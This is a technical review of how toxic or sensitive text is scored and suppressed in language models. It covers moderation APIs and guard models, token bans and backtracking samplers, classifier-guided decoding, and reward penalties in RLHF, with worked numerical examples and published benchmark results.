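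| Service | Harmless texts flagged, explicit set | Hateful texts missed, explicit set | Harmless texts flagged, implicit set | Hateful texts missed, implicit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
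| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Every service missed far more implicit than explicit hate. Perspective's good result on the explicit set may be partly due to familiarity with the source, since Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a competition based on about two million comments from the same platform. Google's service missed little explicit hate because it flagged so much text. It flagged 385 of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people, though only half were toxic.

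To find out what caused the errors, the auditors compared scores for 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the group they named. They also measured how much each word contributed to a score. Both methods address a weakness of error rates, which can differ between groups merely because one group's examples are harder to classify. The auditors concluded that the services often relied on identity words such as "black".

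On a set of machine-written statements, Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful ones, partly because the threshold was too high. It flagged only 1 percent of the harmless ones, and in random pairs of one hateful and one harmless statement, it gave the hateful one the higher score 83 percent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more. In training, a reward can use the raw score without any threshold, so a poor filter may still rank replies reasonably well.

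The figures are from 2024, and providers can change their models without notice. A later audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), suggests that newer systems still have difficulty with context. It tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and at least five members of that group had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

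Agreement between the systems and the community was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all posts. Nearly all systems scored below zero on the n-word. About 59 percent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

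The test put the systems at a disadvantage in two ways. WildGuard's developers built it to judge conversations with chatbots, but here it received isolated posts. The human judges also assumed that the author belonged to the group, information that a system given only the text does not have. A person shown the same text without that information might also hesitate. The systems' errors still matter, but this suggests that some of them come from missing information and would persist with a better model.

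### Guard models and written policies

Perspective is in its last month. Jigsaw processed access requests only until February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved. Many developers have already switched to language models that judge text against a description of what is forbidden.

Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. Its input consists of an instruction, a list of hazard categories and the conversation, and its output is the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a category if the text is unsafe. Developers can turn this into a sensitivity score by comparing the logits of the two words:

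s(x, y) = e^(logit of "unsafe") / (e^(logit of "unsafe") + e^(logit of "safe"))

For example, logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a score of 0.88. The input includes the user's prompt, so the reply "I agree" can score differently depending on what the user said.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take any written policy as input and reason about it before they answer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which have to infer the policy from labelled examples. A hospital could write that anatomical terms are acceptable in medical answers, and the change would take effect at once, without new training data. OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

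A flexible classifier is not necessarily accurate. In one test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the model OpenAI built it from and 43.2 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

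Models make more mistakes when policies are more complex. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules, the middle level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote everything in invented terminology. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0 percent of cases at the easiest level, 35.3 percent at the middle level and 12.9 percent at the hardest. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38.6, 2.0 and 0.2 percent.

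Exact match is a strict standard. If errors on different rules were independent, a score of 54 percent across 16 rules would mean about 96 percent accuracy on each rule. Other language models wrote and checked the test cases, although human experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels in a sample. Even so, the drop in gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the harder levels is too large to dismiss. Its score recovered to 42.3 percent on the middle level when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and put the relevant exceptions beside it. This suggests that its errors came more from difficulty organising a long policy than from difficulty understanding the rules.

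Zhang and colleagues also found that when models failed on the simplest policies, a common cause was matching a keyword while overlooking who was speaking or whether the sentence was a denial. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot's report of someone else's claim as the chatbot's own. The same kind of mistake is much more common with word lists.

Changing the written policy can also shift scores without improving judgment much. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed slurs were allowed. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so ShieldGemma became more lenient towards both. Definitions made the results worse for Llama 3 and WildChat.

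In Hu's comparison, all four specialised guard models flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 33 percent. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Guards can miss even more in unfamiliar settings. *SafePro* (2026) tested them on unsafe workplace tasks for AI agents, and gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5 percent of the tasks while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard detected 10.9 percent.

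### Other languages

Most of this evidence is about English. Perspective supported 18 languages, but it scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Using such scores as a reward without adjusting them would teach a chatbot to write blander German and could let it keep the Hindi insult with almost no penalty. Google Cloud lists full support for nine languages and limited support for five others, including Hindi and Arabic.

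Guard models may do better, since the language models behind them have learned from text in many languages, but published tests provide little evidence of this. Hu's benchmark is entirely in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge questions, and OpenAI notes that these don't measure how well the model classifies content. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3 percent in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. That gap is still a good reason to test how well the model classifies Yoruba text before relying on it.

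### The cost of a careful reader

Price matters because a training run may need scores for millions of replies. At the rates in the 2025 audit, Amazon's service would charge about $1,000 to score a million replies of 1,000 characters each, and Google's would charge about $5,000. A model that reasons about a policy often writes a page of text for a single decision and takes longer. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing in some of its launches. Extra reasoning helps mainly with complicated policies. In *SafePyramid*, it improved GPT-5.5's results only a little on independent rules but a lot on the hardest level.

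OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier on everything and sends only the suspicious texts to the reasoning model. In the earlier example, the second model would have to check 293 replies instead of 10,000. Suppose it confirmed 95 percent of the correct flags and cleared 90 percent of the false alarms. About 90 correct flags and 20 false alarms would remain, and the share of wrong flags would fall from 68 to 18 percent. This calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both flag replies for containing the word "rectum", the second will clear far fewer of the false alarms. It also can't recover the five sensitive replies that the first classifier missed, so the fast classifier needs a low threshold, even though the slow model will then have more replies to check.

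## Blocking words during generation and the effect on fluency

The earliest a program can act on a sensitivity score is when the model chooses each token of a reply. Changing that choice changes the wording, and the damage to fluency ranges from none to complete collapse, depending on the method.

### What a ban does to the next token

Suppose only three tokens can come next, with logits of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the program bans the first token, the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If it lowers the first logit by 2 instead, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Programmers call this adjustment a logit bias. The program adds the bias to the chosen token's logit at every step, and a bias of −100 effectively bans the token.

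The second token is 2.7 times as likely as the third in all three cases. A ban removes a word without indicating which replacement suits the sentence, so the program draws from the words the model already ranked next.

Banning a token changes the model's output distribution more when that token was more likely. Banning a token with probability p divides every other probability by 1 − p, and the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one is −log(1 − p). That is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1 percent, 1.1 for the first token in the example, and 4.6 for a token with a probability of 99 percent. Banning a long list of words that the model would hardly ever use therefore has almost no effect, but banning a single token where the model strongly favors it can ruin a sentence.

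At low temperatures, the same soft penalty can nearly ban a token or have no visible effect, depending on whether the program subtracts it before or after applying the temperature. Temperature is a setting by which the program divides all logits before softmax, and lower values make the output more predictable. At a temperature of 0.1, the logits in the example become 30, 20 and 10, and the first token has a probability of 99.995 percent. If the program subtracts 2 from the first token's logit after this division, the probability is still 99.97 percent. If it subtracts 2 before the division, it picks the second token almost every time.

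### Words made of several tokens

Bans act on tokens, but designers usually want to ban words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself. Banning only "atonic" would avoid this, but by then the model has already written "cat" and has to continue from there. If a model splits "rectum" into "rect" and "um", banning the first piece may also block "rectangle".

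The problem gets worse when a ban also covers related forms of a word. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had language models play the word game Taboo in Italian. One of their methods banned every token that started with the stem of a forbidden word and every token that was itself the start of such a stem. On one card the forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The method banned 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions and "larghezza" ("width"). The average was 469 tokens per card, less than 0.2 percent of the model's vocabulary of 262,145 tokens, but even a small ban makes sentences hard to write if it includes words as common as "for" and "the".

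### Backtracking and soft bans

Paech and colleagues' sampler avoids the fragment problem by waiting until the whole word has appeared, so "cat" alone never triggers it. After each token, it checks whether the text now contains a banned word or phrase, or matches a banned regular expression. If so, the sampler returns to the token where the match began, lowers that token's probability and draws again.

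The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. In terms of logits, this subtracts about 23s. A strength of 1 is in effect a hard ban, and lower values let a word through when nothing else fits.

Paech and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list and s is 0.2. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back one word. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the best one. "Mural" is only about a twentieth as likely, so the sampler discards it and picks "Tapestry" again. It then ignores the match at that position to avoid looping forever.

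With a strength of 0.4, the same numbers would lower "Tapestry" to 0.0001, and the essay would begin with "The art of Mural" about five times in six. Yet 0.4 worked best when Paech and colleagues told models to use a banned phrase exactly three times in a story. It removed about 90 percent of banned phrases from ordinary writing and still allowed them on request. An explicit instruction presumably makes the alternatives even less likely than "Mural" was.

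The main comparison used Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. The model wrote 1,000 stories for each setting, and GPT-5 graded them for grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Without a ban, the stories scored 67.8 out of 100. An ordinary token ban with 8,000 entries reduced the score to 28, and the text was full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Backtracking removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's.

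That improvement may not carry over to sensitive words. The patterns were clichés of machine-written fiction, such as the name "Elara", which Gemma uses about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Removing clichés should itself please a judge of fiction, and a story can use plenty of other names. After a hateful prompt, many likely replacements are hateful too, which is why the word filter on GPT-2 achieved so little. Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work, but they cite a closer precedent. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2025) trained a model to write a special reset token after unsafe text and then retry the sentence.

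Backtracking also cut generation speed by 69 percent with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, because most real uses would need a much shorter list. China's keyword libraries, with their recommended minimum of 10,000 entries, are longer than any list in this test. But the delay comes from matches between the output and the list, and a model in ordinary use should produce forbidden political phrases much less often than Gemma produces the clichés it overuses.

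### Training a ban into the model

To avoid the delay, developers can train the model on the sampler's corrections. Each correction records the text up to the banned phrase, the token that began the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method for training on such pairs without a separate reward model. It makes a chosen continuation more likely relative to a rejected one, and a setting called β limits how far the model moves from its reference copy. Paech and colleagues found that DPO kept pushing the two tokens' logits apart after the chosen token was already more likely, which damaged the rest of the model's writing.

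The proposed alternative, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), has three safeguards. It raises the logits of several replacement tokens at once. It stops raising a replacement's logit once it exceeds the rejected token's by a set margin. It also penalises the squared change in logits, lightly for the replacement and rejected tokens and more strictly for the rest of the vocabulary.

| Gemma-3-12B | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed | Vocabulary diversity | Long-story score |
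|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 0% | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 68.9 | 92% | 101 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 67.5 | 83% | 95 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 63.0 | 82% | 91 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 54.6 | 81% | 74 | 26.9 |

The difference was largest in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition can build up over more text. FTPO also barely changed scores in school mathematics, while DPO lowered Gemma's by two to four percentage points. Without its margin, FTPO removed 98 percent of the patterns, but quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words.

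DPO did poorly in the table partly because β was set to 0.1. With a β of 1.0 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1 percent of quality but removed only 75 percent of the patterns, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. FTPO was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta. The model was so prone to damage that the researchers trained only its output layer, and FTPO removed just 66 percent of the patterns.

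### What a listener can still understand

A grade for writing quality measures how well text reads, but not whether it still informs the reader. The game Taboo tests this directly, because one player has to describe a word without using a set of forbidden words, and another has to guess it. Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and gave them to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a limit of 30 words per description.

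They compared a written instruction with two kinds of token blocking: the broad ban on stems described above and a backtracking method similar to Antislop's. With Gemma, they also tried representation steering. For each forbidden word, they found the internal feature that responded most strongly when the model read "The forbidden word is" followed by that word. As the model wrote, they pushed its internal state away from those features, without mentioning the forbidden words in the prompt.

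| Share of descriptions that kept the rules | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Stems banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Representation steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the answer, which the researchers had neither blocked nor prohibited in the instructions. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the answer on 17.5 percent of the cards under blocking and on 3.1 percent when it was given instructions instead. A ban shifts probability to the next most likely words, which may include one the designers forgot to list.

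Eight people then tried to guess the answers from the models' descriptions. They were right 38.1 percent of the time with blocking, 31.0 percent with steering and 23.4 percent with instructions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructions make a model cautious and vague, while blocking forces it to use less obvious but more precise paraphrases.

The ranking is tentative because the gap between blocking and instructions falls just short of statistical significance. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. Descriptions that leaked the answer may also have made blocking look more informative than it was.

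The researchers also used the two models as automatic judges, but gave them a different test from the human guessers, who had to name the word. A judge model read the description, and the researchers checked whether the first token of the answer was among its ten most likely next tokens. This test is easier because the judge has ten chances and a shared fragment such as "cat" counts as a hit, but it is also harder because a judge that would answer "It is a cat" starts with the wrong token.

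With Gemma as both writer and judge, the judge's top ten included the answer for 21.1 percent of descriptions under steering, 17.0 percent under backtracking and 11.3 percent under instructions. Gemma therefore did best with steering, while people did best with blocking. The results differed even more for human-written descriptions. People guessed 95 percent of the spontaneous ones and 85 percent of the carefully written ones, but Gemma's top ten included the answer for 10.3 and 25.0 percent, respectively. The judges' figures are therefore weak evidence of what a person would understand.

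Some failures are obvious only when someone reads the output. Under steering, 45 percent of the descriptions switched to a language other than Italian, compared with 6 percent under blocking. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma with steering described a small, hard bump on the skin, and Gemma with blocking described a salty drop of liquid such as a tear. Both descriptions were fluent but unrelated to semolina.

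### Guiding each token with a classifier

A word ban applies in every sentence, whereas classifier-guided decoding adjusts the logits according to the text so far. It can therefore penalize the same word more in one sentence than in another.

An early method, PPLM, uses a small classifier to work out how to change the model's internal state before each token, which makes generation about four times as expensive. GeDi leaves the internal state alone and uses small language models, trained on text with and without the unwanted quality, to reweight the next token. *DExperts* (2021) has a simple formula for a similar idea:

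softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z stands for the main model's logits, z⁺ for those of an "expert" trained on harmless text, and z⁻ for those of an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. If the expert gives an insult a logit of 1, the anti-expert gives it 4, and α is 2, the insult's logit falls by 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. A word to which both models give the same logit in that sentence is unaffected, even if it would be rude in another context.

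*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaced the two extra models with a single reward model. Its method, RAD, takes the 20 or 50 most likely next tokens, adds each to the text so far, and has the reward model score each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. It then samples the next token from softmax(z + bρ), where ρ is the reward and b is the steering strength. When b is 100, a difference of 0.05 between two tokens' rewards changes their relative odds by a factor of about 150, so small errors in the reward model can decide the next token.

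The reward model has to score unfinished sentences, which are rare in the training data of ordinary classifiers. Deng and Raffel therefore trained RAD's reward model to predict a whole comment's label from each of its prefixes, giving longer prefixes more weight. The model can also reuse earlier calculations when a new token is added, which saves a good deal of computation. Even so, running GPT-2 Large with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as running it alone. The same small reward model adds only about 3 percent for LLaMA 65B, a much larger model.

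These are Deng and Raffel's results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words divided by the length of the text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.384 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
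| DExperts | 0.201 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.183 | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| RAD, strength 300 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.76 |

At moderate strength, RAD performs better than the older methods, with the lowest toxicity of the four methods and only a small rise in perplexity. Stronger steering lowers toxicity further but makes the text less predictable and less varied. At a strength of 100, RAD lowered toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148 for GPT-2 Large but only from 0.337 to 0.232 for LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect the effect is smaller on LLaMA because LLaMA and the reward model split words into different tokens, which distorts the rewards.

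*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASA, a method that uses the language model's own internal representation of a text instead of a separate reward model. The researchers calculated a boundary between toxic and non-toxic representations from about two million labelled comments. SASA favours tokens that move the text further onto the non-toxic side.

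They also proved that a formula of RAD's kind gives the best possible trade-off, at each step, between a high score and a small KL divergence from the original probabilities, with a KL penalty weight of 1/b. Steering during generation thus has much the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it works one token at a time and doesn't change the model.

The next results are for Llama-2-7B on the "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which reliably provoke toxic text. The word filter banned the 403 entries in Shutterstock's English list.

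| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.870 | 5.3 |
| RAD, strength 500 | 0.481 | 7.3 |
| SASA, strength 10 | 0.829 | 5.7 |
| SASA, strength 10, with word filter | 0.517 | 14.2 |
| SASA, strength 500 | 0.426 | 7.2 |
| SASA, strength 500, with word filter | 0.178 | 19.7 |

Adding the word filter to strong steering cut toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 and raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. The filter caused most of the loss of fluency, since perplexity was already 14.2 with the filter on and steering almost off.

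The same list had barely helped GPT-2 in 2020. The effect was probably larger here partly because many of the challenging prompts contain swearwords, so listed words are often the most natural continuation and banning them changes the output a lot. Perspective, which scored the output, also reacts strongly to swearwords. If the program blocked words by their first tokens, it would also have blocked many harmless words that start with the same tokens, which would help explain the jump in perplexity.

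*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) introduces TIDE, a method that changes the numbers representing the prompt in the model's input and leaves the logits alone. TIDE makes small random changes to these numbers, has the model continue each version, and scores the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. It uses the scores to estimate which direction reduces toxicity, takes a step that way, and repeats until the score is below 0.5. The changes are so small that the numbers still decode to exactly the original words.

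GPT-2 Large was tested on the challenging prompts at two temperatures, with three continuations per prompt at the low temperature and 25 at the high one. The two halves of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

| Method | Maximum toxicity, temperature 0.1 | Perplexity, temperature 0.1 | Maximum toxicity, temperature 1.0 | Perplexity, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 4.1 | 0.912 | 7.7 |
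| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 5.5 | 0.519 | 10.8 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 7.2 | 0.366 | 12.2 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.579 | 4.2 | 0.448 | 13.6 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.5 | 0.324 | 14.0 |

SASA has almost no effect at low temperature, because one token is so much more likely than the others that SASA's adjustments rarely change which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias tested GeDi and DExperts only at low temperature, where GeDi had a toxicity of 0.297 and a perplexity of 7.5, and DExperts had a toxicity of 0.527 and a perplexity of 4.2.

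TIDE looks better than RAD at equal perplexity, but it had an advantage in this test because it optimized directly for the scorer used to grade it. When Saglam and Kalogerias graded the low-temperature continuations with Detoxify instead, TIDE's lead over RAD at strength 50 shrank from 0.053 to 0.007, though TIDE was still clearly ahead on two of the three other models they tested. TIDE is also slower, taking 4.4 seconds per prompt with GPT-2 Large compared with 0.6 for RAD.

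### Drawing whole replies again

Rejection sampling avoids token-level changes. The program scores each finished reply and, if the score is above a threshold, discards it and draws another. If a share q of the replies fail, the program needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, which is about 1.4 when 30 percent fail and 33 when 97 percent fail.

Filtering whole replies works like a token ban, but on replies instead of tokens. It removes the replies that fail and divides the probability of every other reply by 1 − q, where q is the total probability of the failing replies. The unmodified model could have written any passing reply from start to finish, so the method does not force an ill-fitting word into the middle of a sentence.

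Rejection sampling takes extra computing time and delays the output, because the user can't see any text until a complete reply has passed. Ko and colleagues list resampling after a quality check among the simpler ways to reduce toxicity, but they did not test it against SASA. It is a sensible choice when failures are rare, as they should be for an ordinary chatbot. On prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text, the program may run out of attempts, and the operator then needs a stock reply.

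### Why low perplexity can mislead

Dull text can have very low perplexity. Suppose a model writes a five-token phrase, giving each token a probability of 0.1, then repeats the phrase three times, giving each repeated token a probability of 0.9. The whole text has a perplexity of 1.9. Twenty varied tokens with probabilities of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, even though most people would prefer to read them.

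This happens in practice, as in one of SASA's published continuations, "It's not even funny anymore. It's not even cute anymore". Lowering the temperature of unsteered GPT-2 Large from 1.0 to 0.1 nearly halves its perplexity, as the last table shows, but this makes the text more predictable without improving the writing. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs that always searched for the most probable text produced bland, repetitive prose.

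Perplexity also depends on the model doing the predicting and on the experimental set-up, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.1-8B appeared more fluent than Qwen3-4B, with a perplexity of 3.5 against Qwen's 4.3. When Qwen3-14B scored both, the order reversed, with Llama at 4.5 and Qwen at 4.1. Deng and Raffel report a perplexity of 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, while Ko and colleagues report 6.6. Ko and colleagues nevertheless printed GeDi's 60.0 from Deng and Raffel's paper beside their own figure.

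Perplexity and direct ratings of fluency do not always change together. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steered selected parts of several models away from toxicity and had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of the resulting text on a three-point scale. With an older steering method, Qwen-7B's perplexity rose only from 9.5 to 9.8, but its fluency rating fell from 1.58 to 1.14. LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity rose from 13.0 to 19.4, while its rating stayed at about 1.5. The ratings varied considerably between runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

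Very strong steering made the text less fluent by both measures. In one setting, Wang and colleagues reduced LLaMA-3-8B's average toxicity from 0.475 to 0.011, but perplexity more than doubled to 29.9 and the fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45. This would have looked like their best result for that model if they had measured only toxicity.

Counting distinct words or word pairs helps to catch repetition, but random words would also score well. In Deng and Raffel's comparison, PPLM's text was slightly more diverse than the unsteered model's but had nearly three times its perplexity. Using perplexity and diversity together catches more problems than using either alone, but neither would show that a smooth, varied description of semolina is really about a pimple. A person has to read the text to find that. Wang and colleagues had two people rate 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing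 which method had produced them. Average fluency was only slightly lower with their own method at moderate strength (1.79 out of 2) than without steering (1.89).

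## Penalties in the training reward

A penalty in the training reward avoids the extra computing time that steering adds to every reply. It applies to whatever the policy writes during training, whereas DPO and FTPO train on prepared pairs of texts.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt x, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[r(x, y) − λs(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

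Here y is a reply from the policy, r(x, y) is its helpfulness reward, s(x, y) is its sensitivity score, and E is the average over the policy's replies. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of sensitivity. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the reply. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

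If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(x, y) − λs(x, y))/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp((r(x, y) − λs(x, y))/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With this definition of π_opt, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

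Ko and colleagues' result for steering has the same form but applies to single tokens. Nobody can calculate Z for whole replies because there are too many possible replies, so trainers sample some and adjust their probabilities. This moves the model toward the optimum given by the formula, but training runs stop before reaching it.

### Three replies to a medical question

Suppose a patient asks about bleeding and the model has only three possible replies. The frank one names the rectum, and the scorer marks it as fully sensitive. With β at 0.25, the formula gives these probabilities:

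| Reply | Reference probability | r | s | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Vague | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mean helpfulness | 0.79 | | | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

At λ = 0.5, for example, the frank reply gets 0.6 × exp(0.5/0.25) = 4.43, the vague one 3.31 and the refusal 0.15. Dividing 4.43 by the total of 7.89 gives the frank reply a share of 0.56.

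The vague reply gains the most probability. It stays 22 times as likely as the refusal at every λ because the penalty applies to neither. A developer who tracked only refusals would see them rise from 0.4 to 4 percent and could miss the much larger shift towards vague replies. At λ = 1, the model is less helpful than it was before any reinforcement learning.

β determines how sharply the policy reacts to λ. Without a KL penalty, the policy would settle on whichever reply had the highest net reward, which is the frank one below λ = 0.4 and the vague one above it. With β at 0.05, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the frank reply's share from 94 to 21 percent. With β at 0.25, the same change cuts it only from 74 to 56 percent. Developers who lower β to speed up learning may therefore have to choose λ again.

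### What to subtract

A word list identifies the token that matched, so the trainer can penalise that token alone. A classifier usually gives one score for the whole reply. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) attached both the reward and the penalty to the reply's last token. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, called a critic, estimates how much each earlier token helped or hurt. PPO also keeps updates small. In *Safe RLHF*, once a token's probability had moved 10 percent from its value before the update, moving it further in the same direction did not improve the training objective.

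Penalizing each token makes the total penalty depend on length. If the trainer adds up the penalties, an answer that mentions the rectum five times receives five times the penalty of one that mentions it once. If the trainer averages them, the policy can reduce the penalty for a slur by writing more. At one unit per listed word, the average penalty for a single slur is 0.02 in a 50-word reply and 0.005 in a 200-word reply.

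A yes/no penalty is the same for a reply just over the threshold as for the worst one, so the policy gains nothing by moving from vicious to merely rude. A graded penalty shrinks with every improvement, but it can keep shrinking after the text is already harmless. Hugging Face's training recipe, *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, compared several graded rewards, and training ran most smoothly with the classifier's raw logit for "neutral". Probabilities flatten out near 1, so an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to a probability reward but about 2.3 to a logit reward. The larger difference gives the policy more to learn from, but also more incentive to keep raising the score of text that is already clean.

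Most designs add the penalty to the other rewards. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences harmlessly. The reward was λ times a classifier's probability that the rewrite was non-toxic, plus a score for similarity in meaning to the original, with λ set to 5. An unrelated sentence with a non-toxic probability of 1 and a similarity of 0 would therefore earn 5, more than the 4.65 for a faithful rewrite with a non-toxic probability of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.9.

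Multiplying the two numbers would reverse that order, giving 0 for the unrelated sentence and 0.68 for the faithful one. But when rewards are negative, as they often are with learned reward models, a multiplied penalty can raise them. For example, halving a reward of −2 because the text is sensitive raises it to −1. Rule-based rewards and safe-completions replace such simple formulas with a judgment of the whole answer.

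### Adjusting λ to meet a limit

Designers seldom know in advance which λ will give an acceptable rate of sensitive replies. Dai and colleagues had the training algorithm adjust it during the run. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones, serves as the sensitivity score.

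They set a limit on the average cost and updated λ by the rule

log λ_new = log λ + αλ(average cost − limit)

where α controls the speed. In the later rounds α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92, and helpfulness counts for more. The trainer also divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so a large λ changes the balance between the two goals without making the steps larger.

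The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 53.08 percent of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement, since each round also brought new labelled answers, and the later rounds added prompts on which the previous model had failed.

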